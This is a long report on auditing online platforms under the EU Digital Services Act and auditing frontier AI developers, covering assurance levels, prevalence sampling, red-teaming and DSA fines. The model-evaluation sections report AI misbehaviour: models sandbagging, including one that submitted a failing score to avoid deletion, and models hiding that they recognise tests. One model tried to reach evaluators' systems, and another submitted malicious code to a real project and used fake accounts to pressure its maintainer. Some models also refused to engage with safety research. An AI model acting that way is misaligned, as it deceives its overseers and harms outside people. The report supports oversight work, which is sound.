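| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Very little, chiefly that nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat |

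An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but it could easily miss a capability that takes skill to bring out. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model it tested is the one customers are using. It could also confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company had carried out no large training run in secret. AAL-4 is for situations in which nobody trusts the company at all, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

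Anthropic's failure to run its filters on contractors' chats illustrates the difference. An AAL-1 audit of a public model would probably have found the filters working, because they were running for the public. An AAL-2 audit would have found the gap only if the auditor had happened to sample the contractors' route into the models. An AAL-3 auditor could have examined every route, but would still have had to think of checking the one contractors used.

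EY's YouTube audit does not match any single level of this scale, which Brundage and colleagues designed for AI developers. The audit lasted seven months and included source code, logs and questions to managers, which resembles AAL-2. Yet EY accepted many of management's answers and gave no assurance on the algorithms, which is closer to AAL-1. An auditor can have deep access and still give limited assurance, so a law that guarantees access should also require the auditor to report how it used that access.

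Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading ones. They thought auditors could already manage AAL-1 in January 2026 and AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but if the figure for AAL-2 is about right, one audit would cost as much as the maximum fine for a first violation of the Illinois law. The fine alone would therefore give a developer little financial reason to pay for the audit.

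The scale is still a proposal, and several of the people who proposed it work for organisations that test AI models and might carry out these audits. It also measures only how sure the auditor is, so a very reliable report could still find that a company's safeguards are poor. The column on trust would still be worth adopting at once, because any auditor can list its assumptions, whatever its access. If EY had done this for each duty, readers could have seen that the conclusion about minors on Facebook depended on children giving their real age.

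### When findings should expire

EY's audit covered YouTube up to 31 May 2024, and the public first read such reports at the end of November, six months after the audited period ended. EY warned that digital services can change quickly and that a company's compliance may deteriorate after the audit. The audit report that X (2025) published contains almost the same words. The warning is accurate, but it does not help readers work out which findings still hold.

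Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safeguard settings and how people can access it. If a condition changes, the finding loses its status or drops to a lower level until the auditor reviews it again. Information security certificates and aviation approvals already work partly like this. For example, if an auditor had approved the biology filters on Claude Fable 5 at its release in June 2026, the approval would have lapsed when Anthropic loosened them in August, and the auditor would have had to check whether they still caught the dangerous requests.

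Under the proposal, auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the public product's behavior. A yearly audit like the DSA's would cover only the slow-changing matters, although the DSA separately requires platforms to assess major new features before launch.

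It is hard to decide which changes to a model should cancel an audit finding. Developers adjust their models constantly, so if every adjustment cancelled a finding, no finding would last long. If only a change of model name cancelled one, a company could alter a great deal without losing its approval. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. They expect companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, but at the lower levels an auditor would have little means of noticing a change the company did not mention. An auditor could begin with changes that are easy to define, such as a new model version, a new group of users or a filter that the company has switched off or loosened.

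## What tests can show: sampling platforms and evaluating models

Auditors need tests to answer questions that company records leave open, such as how often users come across illegal content or how much a model could help an attacker. On platforms, they can draw random samples of what users saw, or set up artificial accounts and record what the platform shows those accounts. With AI models, testers give the model dangerous tasks and try to get past its safeguards. The mathematics of sampling is well understood, but sampling is least useful for the most serious AI risks.

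### Estimating how common harmful content is

The usual measure is prevalence, the share of views that went to content breaking a particular rule. Platforms count views instead of posts because, as Facebook (2019) explained, content causes harm by being seen, and some posts are seen far more than others. Sampling views also picks up harm that nobody reports. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that prevalence at their company, the image-sharing platform Pinterest, correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. X, which used reports to estimate the scale of child abuse material, could have sampled views instead.

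The simplest version has four steps:

1. The auditor fixes the rule, the period and the population, for example all views in the EU in May.
2. A computer draws views at random from the platform's logs, giving every view the same chance of selection.
3. Reviewers judge whether the content in each view broke the rule.
4. The auditor divides the number of violating views by the sample size and calculates a margin of error.

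Suppose reviewers check 10,000 views and find 12 violations. The estimated prevalence, p, is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. Another sample would probably contain a slightly different number, so the auditor also calculates a 95% confidence interval from p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n), where n is the sample size:

0.0012 ± 1.96 × √(0.0012 × 0.9988 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0012 ± 0.0007

The interval runs from roughly 0.05% to 0.19%. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. On a platform with a billion views a day, the interval corresponds to between 500,000 and 1.9 million violating views a day. The formula is slightly rough with only 12 violations, and an exact method gives about 0.06% to 0.21%. To halve the margin of error, the auditor needs four times as many views.

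YouTube publishes an estimate of this kind, the Violative View Rate. Google paid Arnold Barnett of MIT to review the method. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) gives the rate for early 2021 as 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. YouTube achieved this precision by sampling about 4,000 views a day for a quarter.

YouTube also used stratified sampling, which divides the views into groups and samples each group separately. Software scored each video on how likely it was to break the rules, and YouTube sorted the views into four risk bands, plus one for videos without a score. It took extra views from the riskier bands, then weighted the results to restore the true proportions. Barnett illustrates the benefit with an opinion poll of 200 people. The margin of error is 4.1 percentage points if everyone has the same chance of selection, but 3.4 points if the pollster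 questions more people from the group whose opinions are most divided.

Pinterest uses a risk score to adjust each item's chance of being sampled. In a year of daily measurements, this put 6 to 11 times as many violating items into samples of the same size. Reviewers, not the score, decide whether an item broke the rule. The reviewer is usually an AI model, which labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for a single policy, and people check a random portion of its decisions.

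### Errors that the interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers only the luck of the draw. Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter most when violations are rare. Suppose the reviewers of the 10,000 views recognise 90% of real violations but wrongly condemn 0.05% of harmless views, which is about five of them. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

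With these figures, the corrected rate is (0.12% − 0.05%) / (90% − 0.05%), or about 0.08%. Reviewers' errors would account for about a third of the measured 0.12%. Pinterest doesn't correct its main figure for these errors, but it monitors the reviewers' error rates separately.

A change in reviewing can also look like a change in the platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the increase to new reviewer training and procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 because the company had tightened its rules on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. To compare one year with the next, an auditor should ask reviewers to relabel part of the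 old sample under the new rules.

Software errors are another reason to repeat the work. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) reports that a faulty database query led the company to slightly overestimate the prevalence of fake accounts on Facebook. Barnett considered YouTube's method statistically sound but had no access to the underlying data or code and did not assess the quality of the reviewers' decisions. Barnett's assessment is good evidence for the design, but only someone who re-ran the calculation could vouch for the 0.18% figure.

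### Language, country and time

An average for the whole EU can hide a serious problem in one language. If a language accounts for 1% of views, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain only about 100 in that language. Even if 2% of those broke the rules, there would be a 13% chance of finding no violations in that language. An auditor who wants a reliable figure for each of the EU's 24 official languages has to sample each one separately, which would take 240,000 reviews at 10,000 per language. Separate samples would be most worthwhile for the languages with the least moderation, such as the 13 for which X had no moderator.

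Sorting content by language or country is difficult. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025), a paper on sampling in DSA audits, describes a TikTok video with German text in the background, a French speaker and an English description. It also shows that reviewers need context, because a comment such as "yes, let's do that" is harmless alone but may be illegal as a reply to an antisemitic threat.

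The timing of a sample can also change the result. An auditor studying risks to elections has to sample during the campaign, since a sample from a quiet month could miss most of the relevant posts. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the increase to real-world events.

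Sekwenz and colleagues also cite research on Twitter in which about 2% of posts became unavailable each month. At that rate, an auditor who collected a sample six months late would miss roughly 12% of the posts. Because platforms delete posts that break the rules, the late sample would probably understate violations. To judge a platform's moderation, the auditor ideally needs one sample from before moderation, showing what people upload, and another from afterwards, showing what users can still see.

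### Turning a sample into a legal judgement

Reviewers need a consistent way to decide whether a post is illegal. Sekwenz and colleagues propose legal content analysis, which turns the relevant laws into a codebook of questions that reviewers answer for each post. At least two people code each post independently, and a team of experts settles disagreements.

The auditor should then report how well the coders agreed, using a measure that allows for chance. If two coders each flag ten of 1,000 posts as illegal but have only five of those posts in common, they agree on 990 posts, or 99%, mainly because nearly all the posts are harmless. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, would be only about 0.5. An auditor who reported the 99% would make the coders' judgements look more reliable than they are.

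Sekwenz and colleagues have not tried the full method on a platform, but they examined 19 first-round DSA reports from platforms and auditors and found large differences in how the reports described sampling. They praise Snapchat for random daily samples and a stated margin of error of 5%. How precise that is depends on the unit, since five percentage points would be far larger than a prevalence of 0.12%, while 5% of the prevalence itself would be a very small margin. Deloitte said it used mathematical models to choose sample sizes but did not name them.

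EY explained its samples more fully. It normally tested 25 items when the population was larger than 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. This can be reasonable for checking a duty the platform must perform every time, such as telling users why it removed their posts. But the sample is too small to measure prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. At YouTube's 2021 prevalence of 0.18%, a random sample of 25 views would contain no violations about 96% of the time.

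### Simulated users

A random sample of views does not reveal how a recommender system would treat a particular kind of person. To find out, researchers can create artificial accounts, known as sock puppets, that differ in only one respect. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, did this on TikTok in December 2025, using the approach that Solarova's comparison of platform audits had recommended. They wanted to know whether advertising aimed at minors matched their interests. The study worked as follows:

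1. The researchers created pairs of accounts in Germany, one for a 16- or 17-year-old and one for a 20- or 21-year-old. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and the same interest.
2. For one day, software taught TikTok the interest by searching for relevant videos, watching them to the end, liking them and bookmarking them.
3. Each account then used TikTok for an hour a day for ten days, watching and liking videos that matched its interest and skipping the rest.
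4. An AI model examined three frames from every video to identify advertisements. It separated formal ads, which advertisers pay TikTok to show, from creators' own promotions, with or without a label.
5. The researchers calculated how many of each account's ads matched its interest. They compared this with how often ads on the same topic reached accounts of the same age with other interests.

They dropped a pair interested in politics because the AI model had trouble classifying its videos. The other three pairs saw 7,095 videos, including 1,346 ads. Creators' promotions, most of them unlabelled, closely matched the minors' interests:

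| Minor's interest | Promotions that matched it | Same topic shown to the other minors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 92% | 6% | 86 points |
| Fitness | 89% | 5% | 84 points |
| Gaming | 93% | 0% | 93 points |

For formal ads shown to adults, the difference was only 10 to 16 points. The DSA's ban on profiling minors for advertising covers formal ads but not creators' promotions, so TikTok could comply with the ban while showing children advertising that matched their interests. An auditor who checked only compliance with the ban would miss this advertising.

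Solarova and colleagues also conclude that TikTok's formal ads complied with the ban, but their sample is too small to show whether TikTok was profiling minors. The three minor accounts received 28 formal ads in total, and the fitness account received none. Three of the gaming account's seven formal ads were about gaming.

The study is also smaller than its 7,095 videos suggest. What an account sees depends on what it watched before, so the videos are not independent observations. The sample contained three simulated minors, each with a new account and a single interest. The accounts liked every video they saw on their topic, so the recommender may have sent them more videos on that topic whether or not they were advertisements. Children would still see advertising matched to their interests in that case, but the result does not prove that TikTok selected those videos because they were advertisements.

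### How testers examine a model

Tests of AI models also use artificial situations. A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could help someone do, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get that help from the product with its safeguards in place. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, covering fields including hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

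In a capability test, testers start with a route to harm, such as breaking into a company's network, and identify the steps where an attacker would need help. They turn those steps into tasks with results they can check, such as finding a flaw they planted in a practice network. Ideally they use a version of the model without safeguards, give it suitable tools and let it try several times. They can compare its success rate with that of human experts or earlier models. The developer uses the results to decide whether the model has reached a threshold in its safety framework.

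In a safeguard test, experts called red-teamers try to make the protected model do what it should refuse. AISI's red-teamers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the red-teamers still found universal jailbreaks, but the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

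### What a thousand refusals prove

If a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests that a tester sends, its true failure rate may still be above zero, because the next request might succeed. The prevalence formula would wrongly give a failure rate of zero with a margin of zero. The tester should instead ask how high the true failure rate could be without making 1,000 refusals very surprising.

If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1−p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

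| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | About 11% |
| 1,000 | About 3 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | About 3 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million trials. If each took ten minutes and the tester ran 100 at a time, the test would last almost seven months, longer than some models remain their company's newest. Even that bound might not be reassuring, because a million attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

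The trials also have to be independent. A thousand rewordings of one request provide much less information than a thousand different requests, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused to engage with the research. A model that refuses has little opportunity for sabotage, so a tester calculating an upper limit on the rate of sabotage should count only the trials in which sabotage was possible.

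### Why attackers break the calculation

Even three million trials would not establish how often a filter will fail in use, because the calculation assumes that future requests resemble the ones in the test, and attackers search for requests that work. If only one phrasing in ten billion gets past the filter, random testing will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds that phrasing can reuse and share it, and the filter's failure rate against people who know it may be close to 100%.

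Platforms also face attackers, such as people who disguise banned videos to get past filters. Prevalence sampling works better against them than model evaluations do against their attackers, because it draws on real views and any disguised video that spreads has a chance of being sampled. The platform can then estimate the damage and improve its filters. If an attacker uses a model to help build a biological weapon, the first success could be the disaster the evaluation was meant to help prevent.

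A safeguard test is therefore more informative when it reports how much effort attackers made instead of how often the safeguard failed. Suppose five specialists spend 200 hours attacking a model and find no universal jailbreak. If the report also describes their access and methods, readers learn how well the model resisted people with those skills and that much time. Readers still cannot conclude that a larger or more skilful team would fail to find one.

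### Why a low capability score proves little

A model may fail a task because of weak elicitation rather than a lack of ability, so a capability score is normally a lower bound, and the true capability may be far higher. For example, a model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A tester who allowed only one attempt would probably record a failure, even though an attacker could keep trying.

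An auditor should ask which prompts, tools and further training the testers tried, and whether more effort was still raising the model's score when they stopped. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, so those tests could have missed dangerous capabilities.

Models can also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings, says that models can sandbag when prompted but that there was no evidence yet of their attempting it spontaneously. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. The threat of deletion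 means this sandbagging was not wholly spontaneous, but the experiment shows that testers cannot always treat a low score as a model's best effort.

Scores can also overstate a model's capabilities if the model cheats. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests but warns that the monitor may miss some cases. A high score is good evidence of a capability only after someone has checked how the model achieved it.

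### Whether a test measures the right thing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and ecological validity, which means that the results hold under realistic conditions. Running many trials cannot make up for a lack of either.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, become less valid over time. Once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly, a benchmark can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Questions can also leak into training data, so that a model reproduces memorized answers instead of solving the problems. Auditors can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, but changing the questions makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

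#### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. IAPS reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, so a tester who searched only the written answers would have missed nearly all of these cases. The previous model identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

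Anthropic has looked for signs of such awareness inside its models. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behaviour audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic counted cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The criticism matters because awareness that makes a model hide dangerous conduct would be much more serious than awareness that makes it slightly more polite.

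Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, tried to measure such an effect. According to Krywko, it gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Auditors who identify themselves may therefore see unusually careful behaviour.

#### Test environments that went wrong

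Two incidents at AISI show why auditors should inspect the test environment as well as the score. In one, the institute had accidentally misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A spreadsheet of results would have listed this as an ordinary failure, although the test couldn't measure whether the model could solve the intended task. It would also have left out the attempt to reach AISI's systems, which was the most important thing the model did. Testers can guard against unsolvable tasks by having a person or a reference program complete each one beforehand.

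The other incident involved people outside the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, during a hacking evaluation in July, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted, and it has since worked on stronger isolation and monitoring for its tests.

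Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for this belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers advise evaluators to take harmful behaviour seriously even if a model says it believed that nothing was real. When a model behaves well in a test it claims to have recognised, there is good reason to doubt that it would behave as well outside the test.

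### Which methods AI auditors can use

Sampling plans would work for anything an AI developer does in large numbers. An auditor could divide a company's conversations by access route, such as the public app, the developer interface, staff access and contractor access, and draw a random sample from each. At Anthropic, even a small sample of the contractors' chats would have revealed that the biological-weapons filters were off. A plan the auditor fixed in advance would also keep the company from choosing convenient cases.

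Independent re-running should also work for model evaluations. An auditor could repeat some of a developer's tests with the same tasks, settings and exact model version, then investigate any differences in the results. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible. But re-running a test in a faulty environment would reproduce the fault, so the auditor should rebuild part of the environment independently.

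AI developers could state uncertainty as platforms do, but a margin of error alone would not let readers distinguish a safe model from a weak test. A useful report would give the number of independent trials, the highest failure rate compatible with the result, the effort spent on elicitation and how often the model appeared to recognise a test.

Monitoring after release is clearly useful for measuring frequent harms. A developer could sample real conversations about suicide and estimate the share of dangerous answers with the same formula that platforms use for videos, although reviewers would need strict privacy rules. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample models' behavior when the models do not detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use do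 not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, and AISI already tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

A developer cannot infer the risk of a rare catastrophe from how often one has happened, so this method does not carry over from platforms to AI models. Even if disasters happened at random and at a constant rate, three years without one would be compatible with an average of one a year. Attackers and models both change, so the real uncertainty is greater. The developer has to argue from what its model can do, how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and who could make that effort.

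## What auditors conclude and what follows

After the tests, an auditor working under the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives a conclusion on each obligation and then an overall opinion on the platform. In the first round, published in November 2024, nearly all the overall opinions were negative, even though most of the conclusions on individual obligations were positive.

### How one failure decides the overall opinion

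Under the Commission's audit rules, a single breach makes the auditor's overall opinion negative. If the auditor finds no breach but has remarks, the opinion is positive with comments. It is positive only if every conclusion is positive. A platform that met 59 of its 60 duties would therefore get the same overall opinion as one that breached 40 of them.

Accountants usually distinguish a qualified opinion, which means that a company complied except in certain respects, from an adverse opinion, which means that it did not comply. In the first round of DSA audits, "negative" covered both, according to *From regulation to reality*, an article in the trade magazine *Compact*.

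Readers also need to know how much assurance an opinion gives. DSA auditors must give reasonable assurance that the platform complied, not just limited assurance that they saw no sign of a breach. The difference matters most when the result is good. A platform that left five of 25 complaints unanswered has a problem at either level of assurance, but if it answered all 25, readers need to know whether the auditor looked hard enough to find any that it missed.

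### The results by round

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 18 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Snapchat) |
| Positive overall | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| No overall opinion | 0 | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) |
| Single conclusions: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single conclusions: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
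| Single conclusions: negative | 11% | 6% |

The figure of 18 for 2024 comes from Compact. KPMG puts the negative share at 84% (16 of 19), apparently because it treats two reports as having no overall opinion.

Overall opinions are more negative than single conclusions largely because failing one duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Suppose a platform has 50 duties and an 11% chance of failing each one, which was the share of negative conclusions in 2024. If the failures were independent, its chance of passing everything would be 0.89⁵⁰, or about 0.3%. At the 2025 rate of 6%, it would still be only about 5%. Real failures cluster on the weaker platforms, so the true chance of passing everything is higher, but even a platform that does most things right will usually get a negative overall opinion.

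Most of the failures concerned duties other than assessing and reducing systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35). Compact reports that platforms had the most trouble showing auditors what they had done about transparency reporting. On Articles 34 and 35, the DSA Observatory found mostly positive conclusions, with or without comments, and only X received a negative one.

Auditors can more easily show that a platform has breached a precise duty than a vague one. An auditor can prove that a platform sent a notice late by checking the date, but to call a risk assessment inadequate, it must first decide what an adequate one would contain. KPMG's figures for 2025 fit this explanation. Auditors gave 87% of platforms a plain positive conclusion on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments, but only 32% on assessing the risks and 30% on reducing them. Most of the others received comments or no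 conclusion.

The negative overall opinions and the positive conclusions on risk in 2024 are therefore both true, but neither measures how safe the platforms were. A platform could receive a negative overall opinion because of one late notice, and a positive conclusion on risk mostly confirmed that the platform had a process.

#### What changed in the second round

Auditors reached no negative conclusions on recommender systems in 2025, compared with 13% to 25% of conclusions the year before, depending on the duty. Other results became worse. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. Negative conclusions on that duty rose from 15% to 43%.

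The overall improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The percentages for individual conclusions exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor replaces a negative conclusion with none, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

Auditors also differed in how they combined their conclusions into an overall opinion. X had no negative conclusion on any duty in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. Wikipedia went from being the only service without a negative conclusion to having the highest share of negative conclusions. KPMG's method may exaggerate that change, because Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each result to every duty within the article.

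#### The 2026 round so far

Companies had not published all their 2026 reports by 1 December, so there are no comparable totals yet. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still refuses to check the age of every visitor despite both findings.

The new totals will be hard to compare with the old ones because the audits cover more. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicted that auditors would check the code of conduct on disinformation for the first time, along with new rules on researchers' access to data. A platform could therefore fail more duties in 2026 than in 2025 even if it got no worse at any of them.

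### No conclusion on duties under investigation

In the first round, auditors issued disclaimers of opinion on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, meaning they stated no conclusion. The Commission was investigating all four platforms' compliance with these articles. The auditors were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advises auditors, in many cases, not to give a conclusion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform's compliance with it.

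The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen, which is a serious concern for an auditor who has to give reasonable assurance. The DSA Observatory sees liability as another motive, since an auditor whose conclusion later contradicted the Commission's could face legal or professional trouble.

Critics reply that the practice removes the auditor where a second look is most needed. Daniel Holznagel, who reviewed the first audits, doubts that it has a legal basis. Investigations and court appeals can also last for years, so a platform could go through several audits without any conclusion on its most disputed duties.

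The critics have the better case. An auditor never sees everything that regulators, researchers and complainants know, and it can state that its conclusion covers only the evidence it examined. The European Commission also wrote in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X, that a positive audit conclusion does not prejudge compliance or prevent the Commission from finding a breach. That does not remove an auditor's liability, so it would help if the Commission formally stated what it expects during an investigation. It had not done so by the end of the second round.

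Meta's case shows that a disclaimer may deprive the public of an auditor's judgment on a platform's risk assessment. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments. EY gave no conclusion on Meta's risk duties in the first round and no overall opinion in the second. EY might have missed the problem anyway, but disclaiming an opinion meant it did not have to take a position.

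### FTI's audit of X

FTI Consulting did not follow the industry guidance when it audited X in 2024. The Commission had opened an investigation into X's compliance with its risk management duties in December 2023, but FTI still gave conclusions on those duties, and some were negative.

FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect each risk. X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data in a separate document but did not produce that document. Keeping the records behind a risk assessment is one of the easiest duties in the law to meet, but FTI could not verify that X had done so and gave no conclusion on that duty.

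FTI's most substantive criticism concerned a policy that X calls "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach". Under this policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected X to examine its risks as well, because a post that stays up can still do harm. For instance, the target of a hateful post can still find it, even if most users never see it in their feeds.

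The DSA Observatory points out that even this audit was mainly about procedure. FTI faulted X for omitting certain analyses but did not measure how much harm X's systems caused. Omitting an analysis is still a real fault, and FTI was the only auditor in that round to give a negative conclusion on the risk duties.

X answered FTI's recommendations in an audit implementation report, which the DSA requires platforms to publish when an audit result is not fully positive. It declined to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk on the grounds that the Commission's investigation was still open, the scope of the duties was uncertain, and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision.

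These reasons are somewhat persuasive in the dispute over "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", where the Commission could interpret the law differently. They are much weaker for the missing document, because no interpretation of the DSA would make it harmful for X to give its auditor an assessment that X said it had already written. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation.

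### From recommendations to enforcement

Most platforms received milder advice than X did. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch. According to the DSA Observatory, the auditors avoided the harder question of whether a particular feature should have had an assessment. A company can follow such a recommendation by writing a policy and training its staff, without reviewing anything it has already launched.

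In *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, Bertuzzi (2024) reports that a Commission official took a more favourable view of the first round, saying that auditors had worked "diligently" and that the round was largely a success. The official said that many companies were already correcting themselves and that a "loose" industry standard was emerging, but did not rule out regulatory action. The Commission was still analysing the reports at the time, three weeks before the publication deadline.

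The later figures on recommender systems give some support to the claim about self-correction. On content moderation, however, KPMG found short-term fixes by platforms but little evidence of lasting effects. Platforms may also have corrected what the auditors could easily check.

The Commission receives the audit and the implementation report, then decides whether to ask questions or open a case. A negative audit does not itself trigger a penalty. According to KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information since the DSA took effect, and 15 had led to investigations. Five of those investigations had reached preliminary findings, and three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

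After a fine, the company still has to submit an action plan, and the European Board for Digital Services gives an opinion on it before the Commission decides whether to accept it. In X's case, the Board was concerned that some proposed measures were insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after X clarified it, according to Tech Policy Press.

### Whether the fines drew on the audits

The first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, drew on an audit, though not on its conclusion. One of the three breaches concerned X's public record of advertisements. The DSA requires this record to be searchable and available through an API, which lets outside software request the data directly.

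X defended itself by arguing that FTI had given it a positive conclusion on this duty. The Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit's outcome "at face-value". FTI had received an error when it tried the API, although its account had every level of access, and the Commission considered that this finding alone pointed to a breach. The Commission also quoted FTI's remark that the search results were "overly challenging for the average user". X blamed its API problems on a bug that it said it had fixed in July 2024.

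The Commission relied most on its own trials. X's tool made people wait 200 seconds for a report. The Commission's investigators bypassed the delay and received reports in 15 seconds without errors, which undermined X's claim that its technical design required the wait. The Commission also cited a researcher who randomly sampled 250 of the advertisements shown to 151 users in France and found only 58% of them in X's record.

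FTI's evidence was therefore more useful to the Commission than its "positive" verdict, which alone would have given the Commission nothing to use. This is a strong reason to require auditors to publish each test and its result. The 2025 audit could not help in the same way on the duties under investigation because BDO gave no conclusions on them.

| Case | Subject | Main known evidence | Known use of an audit |
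|---|---|---|---|
| X, €120 million, December 2025 | Verification badges, advertising record, researchers' access | For the advertising record: the Commission's trials and outside studies | FTI's tests of the advertising record |
| Temu, €200 million, May 2026 | Assessment of illegal products | Test purchases | None; Temu had published no audit by December 2025 |
| AliExpress, €550 million, July 2026 | Assessment and reduction of risks from illegal products | Its risk assessments, its replies to the Commission, third parties and the Commission's tests | None |
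| Meta, preliminary finding, December 2026 | Assessment and reduction of risks from scam advertisements | Public evidence, Meta's replies and complaints from three national regulators | None |

The AliExpress fine is the largest yet under the DSA (Corder, 2026). It penalised failures in duties on which AliExpress's first auditor had given a disclaimer. Investigators tested the platform and found that it recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An auditor could have run the same test, since the DSA gives auditors access to a platform's systems.

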